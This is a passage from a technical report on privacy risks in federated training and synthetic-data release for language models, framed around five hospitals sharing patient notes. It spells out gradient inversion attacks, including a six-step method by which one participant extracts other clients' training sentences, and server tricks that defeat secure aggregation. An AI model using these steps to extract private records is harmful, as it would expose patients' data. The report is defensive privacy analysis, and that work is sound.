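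Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, also hinders an attack by the server, because the server does not know which part was off. GRAB, the attack in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), estimates the dropout pattern together with the text. Feng, Ma and colleagues tested it on BERT-type models without assuming that the server knows the length of each sentence. Under the easier conditions of earlier research, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the text. With dropout on and the table of token vectors frozen, it beat the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points.

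Rounding the numbers in an update can also defeat the original test, because a token that should lie exactly in the plane ends up slightly outside it. The attack in *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) avoids a pass-or-fail test. It starts with a random point, moves it step by step closer to the planes defined by the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest real token. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, rounding the gradients to 16 bits lowered its recovery only from 99% to 95%. DAGER's recovery fell to zero in the same test, although the *DAGER* paper reports over 99% recovery from Llama models at 16 bits. The result evidently depends on how much deviation the attacker tolerates, and perhaps on which calculations are rounded. Most comparisons between these attacks come from the inventors of a rival one, so a competing method may score zero only because nobody tuned it.

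### One hospital against the others

All of these attackers are servers that see each hospital's update separately. The other hospitals see less, since they receive only the new shared model. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, showed in November that this can be enough. Their attacker takes part in the training like everyone else and does the following:

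1. Compare the shared model before and after a round. The difference, divided by the step size, is the average gradient of all participants.
2. Subtract its own contribution, which leaves the average gradient of the others.
3. List the tokens that the others used. In many models each token has its own row of input weights, and the row changes only if the token occurred.
4. Write candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient and by how fluent the model finds them.
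5. Calculate the gradient that each candidate would produce, and accept the candidate only if several of its tokens appear in the real gradient at the same strength.
6. Subtract the accepted sentences from the gradient and start again at step 3.

The subtraction in step 6 makes the attack work on large mixtures. In the main test, four clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small open model with a width of 768, on 32 film review excerpts cut to 16 tokens each. Together, the 2,048 tokens were far too many for DAGER. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 excerpts exactly. Seven more passes, each on a cleaner gradient, raised the total to 100, and the attacker accepted no false excerpts. In smaller tests, the attack took between half a minute and 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

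In the beekeeper's case, any of the five hospitals could run this attack against the other four. A village name in a recovered sentence might reveal which hospital it came from, even though the averaged update doesn't.

According to the paper's abstract, the attack has 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence is real. This held for short texts, but only 80% of accepted sentences were exact for emails of up to 64 tokens and 67% for emails of up to 96 tokens, and the number recovered also dropped sharply. The full attack also requires a design found in Pythia and GPT-J but not in many popular models. A reduced version on GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exact. On the more modern Mistral 7B, it recovered seven excerpts from a small mixture of 32. The attack also assumes that the clients train every weight. If they used LoRA or froze the token table, the attacker would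 not receive the gradients that steps 3 and 4 use. So a hospital with long notes and a partly frozen model faces little risk from this version of the attack, though the idea of separating out one sentence at a time could carry over to other versions.

Every participant can also run the membership attacks described earlier for fine-tuned models against the finished shared model. Averaging over five hospitals weakens the effect of a note that only one of them holds, but it weakens the effect of the beekeeper's history less than most because that history was pasted into sixty notes. A participant has an advantage over an ordinary user because it has a copy of the model from every round and can look for text that the model suddenly predicts better.

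### Bigger batches and more steps

Hospitals can make their updates harder to attack by processing more notes at a time. A batch of 64 discharge notes with 500 tokens each has 32,000 tokens, about eight times the width of Llama-2 7B, which is too many for DAGER's test to work. Other attacks can recover text when the tokens outnumber the width, but their reported limits differ. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80% of sentences when there were up to four times as many tokens as the width, and almost none from much larger batches. Li and Li say that their SOMP attack still recovered meaningful text from 128 long reviews, which would be well past that point. But when Shrikanth and colleagues rebuilt SOMP from its description, it produced no exact sentence in any of their tests. Part of this difference is because those tests counted only exact sentences.

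Large batches probably make today's attacks harder, but they are a poor guarantee of privacy for the hospitals. One part of the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues depends on the number of different tokens in the batch, not the total number. Medical notes reuse the same headings and phrases, so a large batch may contain fewer different tokens than its size suggests. A hospital that has 32 patients with a rare disorder could form a large batch only by including other patients.

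Taking many training steps before reporting an update hides less of a client's text than one might expect. If the token table is frozen, the first layer receives the same inputs at every step, so the total change in its weights is still a blend of those inputs and the plane test still applies. The later layers do shift during training, and they shift more when the steps are larger. *DAGER* tests this with 16 film reviews that a client processed four at a time, ten times over. The attack recovered 95% of the words, compared with 99.8% when the steps were half as large and 84% when they were five times as large. Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in recovery across 20 combinations of step count and step size. However, a hospital that works through 30,000 notes before reporting mixes millions of tokens into one update, and nobody has recovered text from anything like that.

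How a model splits words into tokens also affects these limits. A drug name that becomes five tokens uses five of the available directions, and the attacker has to get all five right. Li and Li tested their attack on Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using film reviews in five languages. For batches of 16, the scores were 84 for English and Chinese, 82 for German, 78 for Italian and 73 for French. They suspect that the model breaks French and Italian words into more pieces. Notes full of rare drug names might be slightly harder to recover for the same reason, but a spread of 11 points is too small to rely on. Vocabulary size hardly matters, since the attacks worked just as well on Llama 3.1, which has more than 128,000 tokens, as on models with far fewer.

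### Hiding updates in a sum

Meerza and colleagues exclude secure aggregation from their study, and the DAGER, GRAB and TIGER experiments also give the server one client's gradient instead of only the sum across clients. Secure aggregation helps against these attacks because the sum covers more tokens than one client's update, but with five hospitals it covers only five times as many.

Clients can calculate the sum of the updates from the change in the shared model, so a server that sees only this sum has no more information than they do. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues therefore works whether or not the hospitals use secure aggregation, and a curious server could run it too. The attack recovered 100 of 128 excerpts from such a sum. Shrikanth and colleagues conclude that aggregation alone does not guarantee privacy, and their experiments support this for small groups with short texts.

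Secure aggregation depends, too, on the server playing fair. A dishonest server has at least three ways around it or around the large batch:

- It can enrol fake participants. Knowing what they sent, it subtracts their updates from the sum, as Shrikanth's attacker subtracts its own. If four of five participants are fake, the remainder is the fifth one's update. Five hospitals that know each other would notice, but an app with a million users might not.
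- It can send different models to different clients. A model with suitably chosen weights produces a gradient of zero whatever the notes contain, so if the server sends that model to every hospital except one, the sum consists of that hospital's update.
- It can tamper with the shared model so that the updates give away more. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Decepticons, in which the server sends GPT-2 with malicious weights and recovers text with high fidelity.

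It is unclear how well clients could detect this. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody has tested Decepticons against a client that looks for tampering. Kalikman and colleagues think clients may notice if they can inspect the model and the protocol, which is one reason why they and most other researchers study servers that follow the rules. Five hospitals are better placed than phone users to detect tampering. They can check that they have all received the same model by comparing a short fingerprint of it each round, which takes almost no effort and rules out the second trick. Each hospital can also recompute the average if it can see the others' contributions, but revealing those would undo the secrecy.

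### Noise and clipping

Clipping an update without adding noise protects it very little. In the example with the bees, halving every number in the gradient does not change the plane. Shrikanth and colleagues still recovered 100 of 128 excerpts after clipping. Meerza and colleagues found that clipping reduced the share of recovered words from 77% to 63% for BERT with batches of four film reviews, probably because their attack also uses the sizes of the numbers.

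Noise is more effective because it moves the plane. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered no sentences at any noise level they tried. Kalikman and colleagues had more success, as the table shows for Gemma 3 4B. Each text had 16 tokens. The noise column headings give the standard deviation of the noise they added to each element of the gradient.

| Texts in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
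|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 94% | 71% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 99% | 93% | 42% | 28% |
| 8 | 92% | 84% | 28% | 19% |

With a single text, the attack recovered most of the words even at the highest level. The low scores for larger batches may not reflect real recovery, because any two English texts share common words. In another of their experiments, an older attack that had clearly failed still scored up to 23%. None of these studies reports what an attacker would score by guessing, so the 19% in the last row could be no better than chance.

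They chose the noise levels by training Gemma on made-up facts and testing its answers. Accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they ran the attack. A hospital training that model could have used that much noise with little loss of accuracy, and nobody knows what the attack would recover at that level. Meerza and colleagues, however, found that BERT lost a lot of accuracy on film reviews when the noise exceeded 0.00001. The same amount of noise affects models differently because their gradients differ in size, so a hospital has to test its own model.

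The experiments also use far less noise than a differential privacy guarantee would require. Meerza and colleagues describe one of their settings as differential privacy, with a clipping limit of 0.3, noise of 0.00001 and batches of four. If they clipped each review separately, one review could move the average by up to 0.3/4, or 0.075, which is 7,500 times the noise. This gives a μ of 7,500 on the scale that Gomez and colleagues proposed, where ε = 10 corresponds to a μ of about 2. If they clipped only the whole update, μ would be even higher. Their attack recovered 59% of the words at that setting, which does not show that differential privacy fails. Kalikman and colleagues add noise without clipping, which gives no guarantee at any noise level because nothing limits how far one text can move the gradient. Li and Li found that recovery from GPT-2 fell from 78% to 10% of the words as the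 noise grew fiftyfold, but they state that this test provides no evidence about formal guarantees.

If a hospital clips its updates and adds enough noise to reach a chosen ε, the bounds from the earlier section also limit gradient inversion. As long as the hospital does both itself before sending anything, the bounds hold for tampered models too, because the guarantee makes no assumption about the weights the hospital receives. If the server adds the noise after collecting the updates, the released model still satisfies differential privacy and the other hospitals learn little, but the server has already seen the updates without noise.

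If each of the five hospitals adds enough noise to hide its own notes, the average is noisier than if a trusted server had added the noise. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so each hospital can add just a fifth of the required variance. The hospitals must then trust each other to add their shares, and they should each add a little extra in case one does not.

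## Federated systems that exchange synthetic data

Instead of sending updates to a readmission model, the hospitals could send information that helps a server write synthetic notes, and the server could train the model on those notes. Researchers have built such systems mostly for phones, because a phone can't hold or train a large language model. What these systems reveal depends on what each client sends, and in some systems the clients still send model updates.

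### What leaves the client

In the simplest design, each client, such as a hospital, writes synthetic records and sends them to a server. The server sees every record and knows who sent it, so each hospital's patients face all the attacks on synthetic text and tables, without other hospitals' data mixed in to help conceal them. A hospital can add noise for differential privacy, but it must add all of it alone. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, explain that secure aggregation lets clients share the noise only when they send numbers that a server can add up, so it does not work for texts.

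Clients can instead send scores. The server generates candidate texts, and each client reports how closely they resemble its own records. With secure aggregation, the server obtains only a noisy total for each candidate.

In other designs, clients send part of a generator. In *ALIGN-FL* (Gulati, Groß and Wunder, 2025), each client trains an encoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into an image. The client sends only the decoder. The server samples images from all the decoders and trains its own model on them, so it has the same access as a model-based attacker. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (2023) rates generators as more exposed than their samples, because a generator may have memorised additional private information.

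| What leaves the client | What the server sees | What other clients see | What the final user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | Each client's records | The records, if the server passes them on | The records or a model trained on them |
| Noisy scores | The total score of each candidate | The next candidates, which earlier scores have influenced | Synthetic texts or a model trained on them |
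| A decoder | Each client's decoder and unlimited samples from it | Nothing, unless the server shares its model | A model trained on the samples |
| Updates to a shared generator | Each update, or their sum | The generator after each round | Samples from the generator |

Gulati and colleagues tested leakage by giving each of five clients two kinds of handwritten digit and hiding a few pictures of clothes among one client's digits. Without protection, the system generated pictures of the clothes. When the client trained its whole autoencoder (encoder and decoder) with DP-SGD, the clothes came out as ordinary digits, but the accuracy of a classifier built on the server's model fell from 74% to 52%. When the client added noise only while training the decoder, the part that leaves the client, the output still showed traces of the clothes, probably because the unprotected encoder kept passing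 details to the decoder.

### Scoring what the server wrote

*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adapts Private Evolution, the voting method described earlier, to federated text. The server starts with public web texts as candidates and sends every client an embedding of each one. Each client uses its own texts to vote and adds a share of the noise, and secure aggregation sums the votes. The server keeps the popular candidates, blanks out some of their words, has a language model fill the gaps, and repeats the vote. Finally, Llama 2 7B writes many more texts in the style of the remaining candidates.

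They tested this with 1,250 clients on four datasets, protecting everything a client held at ε = 1.29 and 7.58. Small models trained on the synthetic text predicted the next word as well as or better than models trained on the devices with the same protection. The method took about a ninth as many rounds and a hundredth of the communication per round. However, three of the datasets were public web text assigned to clients at random, so those clients lacked the distinct habits of real people. Llama 2's original training data may also have included some of that text.

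The successor, POPri, uses the scores to train the generator instead of only selecting its output:

1. The server picks three public passages at random and asks Llama 3 8B to write a fourth. It makes 1,800 prompts this way and has the model answer each one ten times, which gives 18,000 candidates.
2. It sends the clients an embedding of each candidate.
3. Each client calculates how similar each candidate is, on average, to its own texts.
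4. The client shrinks its list of 18,000 scores to a length of at most 1, adds its share of the noise and submits the list through secure aggregation.
5. For each prompt, the server takes the answer with the highest total as the good example and the one ranked fifth as the poor example.
6. It fine-tunes the model to prefer the good answers, using a standard technique called direct preference optimisation, and starts the next round with the improved model.
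7. After the last round, the model writes a million synthetic texts. The server trains a small model on them and sends that model to the clients.

Using the lowest-ranked answer as the poor example worked less well, probably because it was so unlike the clients' texts that the model learned little from the contrast. If the two answers were ranked almost equally, the noise could reverse their order.

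Hou, Wang and colleagues tested POPri on about 72,000 biology abstracts and 133,000 speeches from the US, UK and Canadian parliaments. All of these texts were newer than Llama 3's training data, which avoids the contamination problem. The table shows the percentage of next words that a small model, DistilGPT2, predicted correctly at ε = 1.

| How the small model was trained | Abstracts | Speeches |
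|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| Federated learning with noisy updates | 61.7 | 69.2 |
| Synthetic text from PrE-Text | 66.3 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic text from POPri | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Real private text, no privacy protection | 72.2 | 74.5 |

POPri closed 69% of the gap between public and private training on the abstracts and 48% on the speeches, while federated learning closed about a tenth.

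The noise explains part of the difference. POPri and federated learning both added noise with a standard deviation of 19.3 times the clipping limit to every number in the total. A federated learning update has 82 million numbers, so the combined noise has a length of about 175,000 times the clipping limit, more than twice the 72,000 that all the clients' clipped updates could reach together. For POPri's 18,000 scores, the combined noise is only about 2,600 times the limit. A model can still learn from the noisy updates because the noise points in a random direction, but it learns much more slowly.

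The scores are still useful only with many clients. Suppose a typical candidate has a similarity of 0.10 to each client's texts and a good one has 0.12. After clipping, 72,000 clients give them totals of about 537 and 644, a clear difference against noise of 19.3. With 1,000 clients, the difference is only 1.5, too small to detect against the same noise. Five hospitals could use the method only if it protected individual notes or patients, with each note or patient contributing its own scores.

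The comparison with federated learning is probably too favourable to POPri. Raising ε from 1 to 7 cut the noise almost sixfold, yet the accuracy of federated learning did not change. Something other than noise, perhaps the cap of 20 rounds, seems to have limited its accuracy. The POPri server also chose which version of the generator to keep by comparing the output with real held-out text, which a server in practice would not have.

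The protected unit is also smaller than the word "client" suggests, because each abstract or speech counted as a client. Only 1,930 people gave the speeches, about 69 each. On the μ scale, ε = 1 here corresponds to 0.23 for one speech. The limit grows in proportion to the number of speeches, so it is about 16 for a typical speaker, which allows an attacker near certainty. The protection would be almost as weak for the beekeeper's sixty notes.

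### What the scores reveal

An unprotected list of POPri scores would let the server work out the average embedding of a client's texts, apart from its overall scale. Each score compares a candidate's embedding, which the server knows, with this average, which consists of 384 unknown numbers. The server would have 18,000 equations for 384 unknowns. If the client held a single note, the average would be that note's embedding, and models exist that turn embeddings back into text.

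The protection therefore depends on both the noise and secure aggregation. When 72,000 clients share the noise, each adds only about 0.07 to each score. If the server obtained one client's list, μ would be about 14 after a single round, which doesn't meaningfully limit what the server could learn. Federated learning that divides its noise the same way has the same weakness.

*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) measured what a server can learn from noisy vote totals when secure aggregation works. It audited Private Evolution at Meta, with about 100 voters per round and up to 64 reviews or tweets per person. The proven privacy guarantee for one round was ε = 1.695, covering everything a person had written. In most versions of the attack, the server replaced 64 of its 8,192 candidates with probes designed to attract one person's votes. Every client received the same list, so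 the probes did not violate the protocol.

| What the server put among the candidates | Measured minimum ε, reviews | Measured minimum ε, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| The best-chosen paraphrases of the person's texts | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Random strings, for an invented person who wrote such strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The best paraphrase attack could shift the odds that the person took part by a factor of about 1.8 for reviews and 2.0 for tweets, while the proof allows up to 5.4. The random strings came closest to the limit because nobody else voted for them. A patient whose notes resemble nobody else's falls between the paraphrases and the random strings. These figures are for one round, and every further vote adds to the privacy loss.

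Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) object in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* that voting requires users to be online for many rounds. In their method, each user takes part in at most two short phases. Users' devices sort embeddings into the boxes of a random grid, and the system releases a noisy average only for boxes that hold many texts. A model then writes text from each average. The method needs two servers that do not collude, and each user contributes one text.

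Bao and colleagues also address a gap in differential privacy. A generator with a small ε may still write something very close to the beekeeper's note, as long as it would have been almost as likely to do so without that note. They add a rule that makes output near any rare text unlikely, whatever its source. This would make chance matches with the beekeeper's note less likely, but it would also remove the rare disorder from the data.

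### Generators small enough to fine-tune

Unlike voting, fine-tuning can teach a generator the clients' own wording, but most clients can't fine-tune a model with billions of weights. In *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose CTCL, a system with a smaller generator. They had a model describe 430 million public documents, then trained a generator with 140 million weights to write a document from its description. Separately, they sorted Wikipedia into 1,300 topics, each with ten keywords.

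CTCL counts how many private records belong to each topic and adds noise to the counts. It then fine-tunes the generator with differential privacy to write each record from its topic's keywords. The generator can then write as many texts as needed, in the proportions given by the noisy counts. Tan and colleagues compared small models trained on 400,000 of these texts with the same models trained directly on the private records. The table gives the percentage of next words predicted correctly.

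| Collection | Training data | No privacy limit | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | Private records | 46.0 | 34.1 | 30.4 |
| Medical abstracts | CTCL synthetic text | 44.6 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Requests to chatbots | Private records | 31.9 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| Requests to chatbots | CTCL synthetic text | 24.9 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Conversations between people | Private records | 40.1 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
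| Conversations between people | CTCL synthetic text | 36.4 | 32.6 | 29.3 |

Without a privacy limit, direct training always did better than training on synthetic text, which loses detail. With noise, training on synthetic text did better. Much of this reversal comes from the public documents. When Tan and colleagues left out the generator's training on descriptions, the model trained on its output did almost as well without noise, but its perplexity more than doubled at ε = 1. The advantage over direct training was also larger with less private data. At ε = 1, CTCL beat direct training at classifying reviews by 14 points with 8,396 reviews of research papers, but by less than one point with 1.9 million reviews of businesses.

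These tests kept all the private records in one place and protected each record separately. Five hospitals running CTCL together would have to send generator updates as well as topic counts. Those updates would be open to gradient inversion unless each hospital added noise before sending them.

*Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Gounley and Hanson, 2026) combines model updates and votes for organisations with unequal computing power. Well-equipped clients fine-tune the generator with DP-SGD, and the others vote on its output. Every client also sends noisy counts of its records by category. The privacy loss for a record therefore comes from training and counting at a well-equipped client, and from counting and voting elsewhere.

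In one test, medical abstracts were divided among 20 clients, and only one client did the fine-tuning, with ε = 8 per abstract. A classifier trained on the resulting synthetic abstracts identified whether real abstracts concerned chemicals and drugs with 62% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 80% after the other 19 clients voted, but was only 64% when eight clients did the fine-tuning and none voted. Poorly equipped hospitals could therefore contribute a great deal by voting, without sending model updates.

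### Synthetic tables that stay at home

A system can keep its synthetic data on clients' machines and still expose model updates. In *Concordia* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), hospitals and lenders are not allowed to share even synthetic tables. Each client uses a language model to write synthetic rows locally and trains a LoRA adapter on them to make predictions. Each client also trains a scorer, a small model that rates how useful each row is, and the clients exchange scorers to improve one another's generators.

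According to the main text, only the scorers leave the client and the adapters stay there. In the conclusion and appendices, however, the server also collects and averages the clients' adapter updates. The appendix lists an upload of 72 megabytes per client per round, including 66 for the adapter. If that is what the system does, more than 90% of each client's upload is an ordinary model update.

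The adapter learns only from synthetic rows, so a successful gradient inversion would recover those rows first. But each prompt includes five example records, apparently the client's own, and in earlier tests some language models copied digits from such examples. A patient's values could therefore pass from the prompt into a synthetic row and then into the update. The scorers can carry less information about real records, because validation records affect them only through a single error figure, which the client recalculates about 100 times per round. However, clients receive each other's scorers separately, so averaging does not hide them.

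Huang and colleagues do not claim a formal privacy guarantee, and they acknowledge that adapters and scorers may leak information. They recommend secure aggregation, access controls and, where appropriate, clipping or noise, but did not test the system with privacy attacks. The three hospitals each had only 93 to 231 patients for training, few enough that copying of training records is a concern.

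### Paying by the round or by the release

Collecting scores costs as much privacy as collecting updates. In the POPri experiments, both methods needed the same noise for the same ε because each client contributed one clipped vector per round. If every client takes part in all T rounds and the noise is σ times the clipping limit, then

μ = √T / σ.

Twenty rounds at σ = 19.3 give μ = 0.23, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.9. The paper's more cautious calculation gives an ε of 1.

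The two approaches differ when the hospitals want another model. Federated learning needs another 20 rounds of training on the patients' records, which adds to the privacy loss. With a differentially private synthetic dataset, the hospitals train the next model on the texts they already have, which is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. The table assumes that each model takes 20 rounds at the same noise level, with δ = 0.000003.

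| Models trained | μ, new updates each time | ε, new updates each time | ε, one synthetic dataset reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

To train ten models with a total privacy loss of 0.9, federated learning would need about 3.2 times as much noise in each as it would for a single model. Discarded models also add to the total, so if a team tries five learning rates on the private records, all five models count, even if it keeps only one.

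Compared with federated training, a synthetic dataset does not reduce privacy loss if the hospitals use it for only one model, or if they must make a new one each time they train. Suppose they want a model that reflects each month's patients, so they produce a new synthetic dataset every month, in 20 rounds at the same noise. The beekeeper, who visits monthly, is in all twelve datasets by the end of the year, with a μ of 0.80 and an ε of about 3.6. A patient who appears in only one dataset has an ε of 0.9. Updating one federated model every month would cause the same privacy loss.

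A new question can also require the hospitals to use the original records again. If a researcher wants to study the rare disorder and the noise has erased it from the synthetic notes, the hospitals need a second release, which adds to the privacy loss for the same patients. The losses add up even if the two datasets go to different recipients, because the recipients may compare them. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where each synthetic dataset came from and how people use it.

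Without differential privacy, no such accounting applies, and larger releases leaked more in several of the earlier tests.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have attacked a set of original records and both the model updates and the synthetic data made from them. *Federated Generative Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) comes closest. It applies one membership attack to two kinds of image classifier, one trained by federated learning on private images and the other on synthetic images, and finds that the second resists the attack better. But the clients sent only prompts naming the image classes, and the generator never used a private image, so the synthetic images could leak almost nothing about the private ones. The attack also targeted only the finished classifiers, not the model updates or the synthetic images.

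*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.501 for a membership attack on a federated system that generates images with differential privacy. It reports no matching attack on model updates or original images, so the result can't show how much privacy the hospitals would gain by switching to synthetic images.

Subtracting figures from separate studies does not fill the gap. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 78% of the short film review excerpts that other clients had trained on. Meeus and colleagues, working from synthetic film reviews alone, identified 10% of planted real sentences at a 1% false positive rate. The 68-point difference is not meaningful because the first attack reconstructed unknown text, while the second only tested whether the generator had been trained on sentences the attacker already had. Recovering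 a sentence also proves membership, so both results could be expressed as membership rates, but the studies would still differ in text length, number of copies and model size (by a factor of about 45).

Differences in how well developed the attacks are also affect the comparison. Relying on the word-pair attack would have made Mitchell and Andrew's synthetic emails look safer than their stronger detector showed them to be.

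A fair experiment for the five hospitals would go roughly like this:

1. Toss a coin for each patient and use either all of that patient's notes or none of them. Add invented patients with overlapping notes, also chosen by coin toss.
2. Divide the chosen patients among five clients and prepare three releases: the notes with names removed, every update from federated training of a readmission model, and synthetic notes. Make the synthetic notes in several ways, including by fine-tuning and by voting.
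3. Train a readmission model from each release and test it on later patients. Adjust the noise until the models are equally accurate, then repeat the test with ε fixed per patient instead.
4. Attack each release as the server, as another hospital and as an outsider who sees only the final product, using the best method available for that position.
5. Give every attacker the same prior knowledge, such as three facts about a patient. Measure membership at 1% false positives and the share of further facts recovered, and subtract what the same attack achieves on held-back patients.

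The third step matters most, because a release that was useless for training would withstand every attack. The experiment would also need to count what a second and third use add to the total, since synthetic data offers no saving for the first model. Tables would need a separate run, with attacks that look for copied digits as well as similar values.

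## Products in use and how regulators judge them

Apple and Google use private votes, synthetic text and federated training in phone software. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies' own accounts, some of which are much more detailed than others.

### Apple's invented emails

Apple wanted to improve its email summaries without collecting anyone's emails. In a 2025 account, Apple describes a form of the private voting used in several federated systems:

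1. A language model writes many invented messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, without seeing any real email.
2. Apple turns each message into an embedding and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
3. Each device compares them with a small sample of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest.
4. The device sends a noisy signal naming its choice, with no IP address or account identifier.
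5. Apple keeps the most popular messages and can produce variations, such as soccer instead of tennis, for another round.

Each device adds its own noise by sometimes reporting its true answer and sometimes a random one. Users don't need to trust a server to hide their answers, but Apple needs many more answers than it would if a server added the noise. Apple uses the same kind of noise for Genmoji, its custom emoji tool, and can detect a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

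This protects each answer less when devices report their true choice more often. Suppose there are 1,000 messages, and a device reports its true choice 5% of the time and otherwise names one of the 1,000 at random. It is then about 54 times as likely to name a given message when that message is its true choice as when it is not, so ε is 4.0. If it reported its true choice half the time, the factor would be about 1,000 and ε would be 6.9.

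Apple publishes no ε for the email system, doesn't state whether the guarantee covers one answer or everything a person ever sends, and mentions no outside testing. The design limits what an answer can reveal, because a choice among 1,000 messages contains at most ten bits of information, far too little to rebuild an email. But if one of the messages were about a rare blood disorder, choosing it could still be revealing.

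### Google's keyboard

Google trains the next-word models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, by federated learning, so the phones send out model updates. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that more than 30 of these models had differential privacy guarantees. The guarantees protect everything a user contributes to a model, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

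The strongest guarantees required very large numbers of people. For Portuguese in Brazil, more than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds over 14 days, and no phone took part more than twice. That requires at least 12 million phones, so five hospitals could not do the same.

The weaker guarantees are harder to interpret. The first Spanish model for Spain had ε = 8.9, at which the general formula sets no limit on an attack at 1% false positives. But Google also reported the noise as ρ = 0.81, which corresponds to a μ of √(2 × 0.81), or about 1.3. With that μ, the same attack can find at most about 15% of the people who contributed. Google later trained replacements with ε = 5.37 and ε = 3.42. For someone who contributed to all three models, the three ε values add up to 17.7, although a more careful calculation would give a lower total.

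These figures describe what the finished models can reveal. The server adds the noise, so users have to trust it with their updates. In early 2024 only two of the models, Spanish in Spain and English in the US, also used secure aggregation.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes two ways Google uses synthetic text. In one, a large model trained on public data writes chat messages from prompts such as a request to imagine messaging family. The text contains nothing from users of Gboard, Google's keyboard app. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) therefore calls the large models public, and treats the privacy of people in their web training data as a separate problem. Initial training on this text instead of ordinary web text raised next-word accuracy by 22.8% in relative terms. Google still considers federated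 training on real typing critical before launch, so here the synthetic text supplements model updates but doesn't replace them.

The second use is proofreading. Google's Gemini model inserts typing errors into synthetic sentences to make pairs of faulty and correct text. Small models trained on users' phones with federated learning and differential privacy then score how typical each example is, and Google gives the typical ones more weight when it trains the proofreader. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that the weighting also uses a few results from live tests with users. Users' typing can therefore affect the weight of a synthetic example but not its text.

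Xu and Zhang write that synthetic data can mimic user data "without risk of memorization". The claim is justified for this design but would be wrong for a generator fine-tuned on private notes. In their guide, Ponomareva and colleagues, including Xu, call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a "common and dangerous misconception".

### What outsiders can check

| System | What leaves the device | Stated ε | What the ε protects | What outsiders can check |
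|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's email summaries | A noisy choice among invented messages | None | Not stated | Only Apple's description |
| Gboard next-word models | Model updates | 0.994 to 13.69 per model | One user's contributions | Published training methods and privacy calculations |
| Google's analytics in secure hardware | Encrypted data | Set for each task | One upload | The code that handles the data, and the ε |

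*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the last system, which produces statistics instead of synthetic data but goes furthest in letting outsiders verify a privacy claim. Devices encrypt their data before uploading it. The servers process it inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that keep their memory encrypted and can prove which program they are running. A key service, also running in such an environment, gives the decryption key only to programs on a list that the device accepted before uploading. The list and the key service's software appear in a public log, so anyone can compare them with the published source code.

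A language model can summarise each upload inside the sealed environment, and only noisy totals leave it. Users still have to trust that the chip maker is not colluding with Google. An operator could also learn something from the length of encrypted messages or the time a program takes. The privacy guarantee covers one upload, so it is much weaker for a person who sends many. Xu and Zhang expect secure hardware to help with synthetic data too.

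Public bodies have also released synthetic records. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) cites a dataset that the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, published with Microsoft in December 2022 to help counter human trafficking. Its publishers called it the first differentially private synthetic dataset for that purpose. Formal protection matters here because revealing that someone is a victim would itself be harmful.

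Such disclosures can show that a design works at scale. Google could not have launched dozens of models with user-level guarantees if the noise had made them useless. But disclosures cannot rule out a leak, because an ε holds only if the software follows the design, and it does not cover data that reaches the company by another route. A stronger disclosure would include an audit with planted or held-back records, such as the one Aketi and colleagues ran at Meta. Only the company can run that test on the real system, because nobody else knows whose data went in.

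A leak from a synthetic release could easily go unnoticed, since a woman who finds her phone number in a synthetic note can't tell a leak from a phantom disclosure. Leaks from supposedly anonymous real records are easier to establish. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over anonymised data that was not anonymous. As far as the account shows, that case did not involve synthetic data.

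### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if anyone relevant could single them out by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR has no separate category for synthetic data, so the same test applies to a synthetic note as to a real note without a name.

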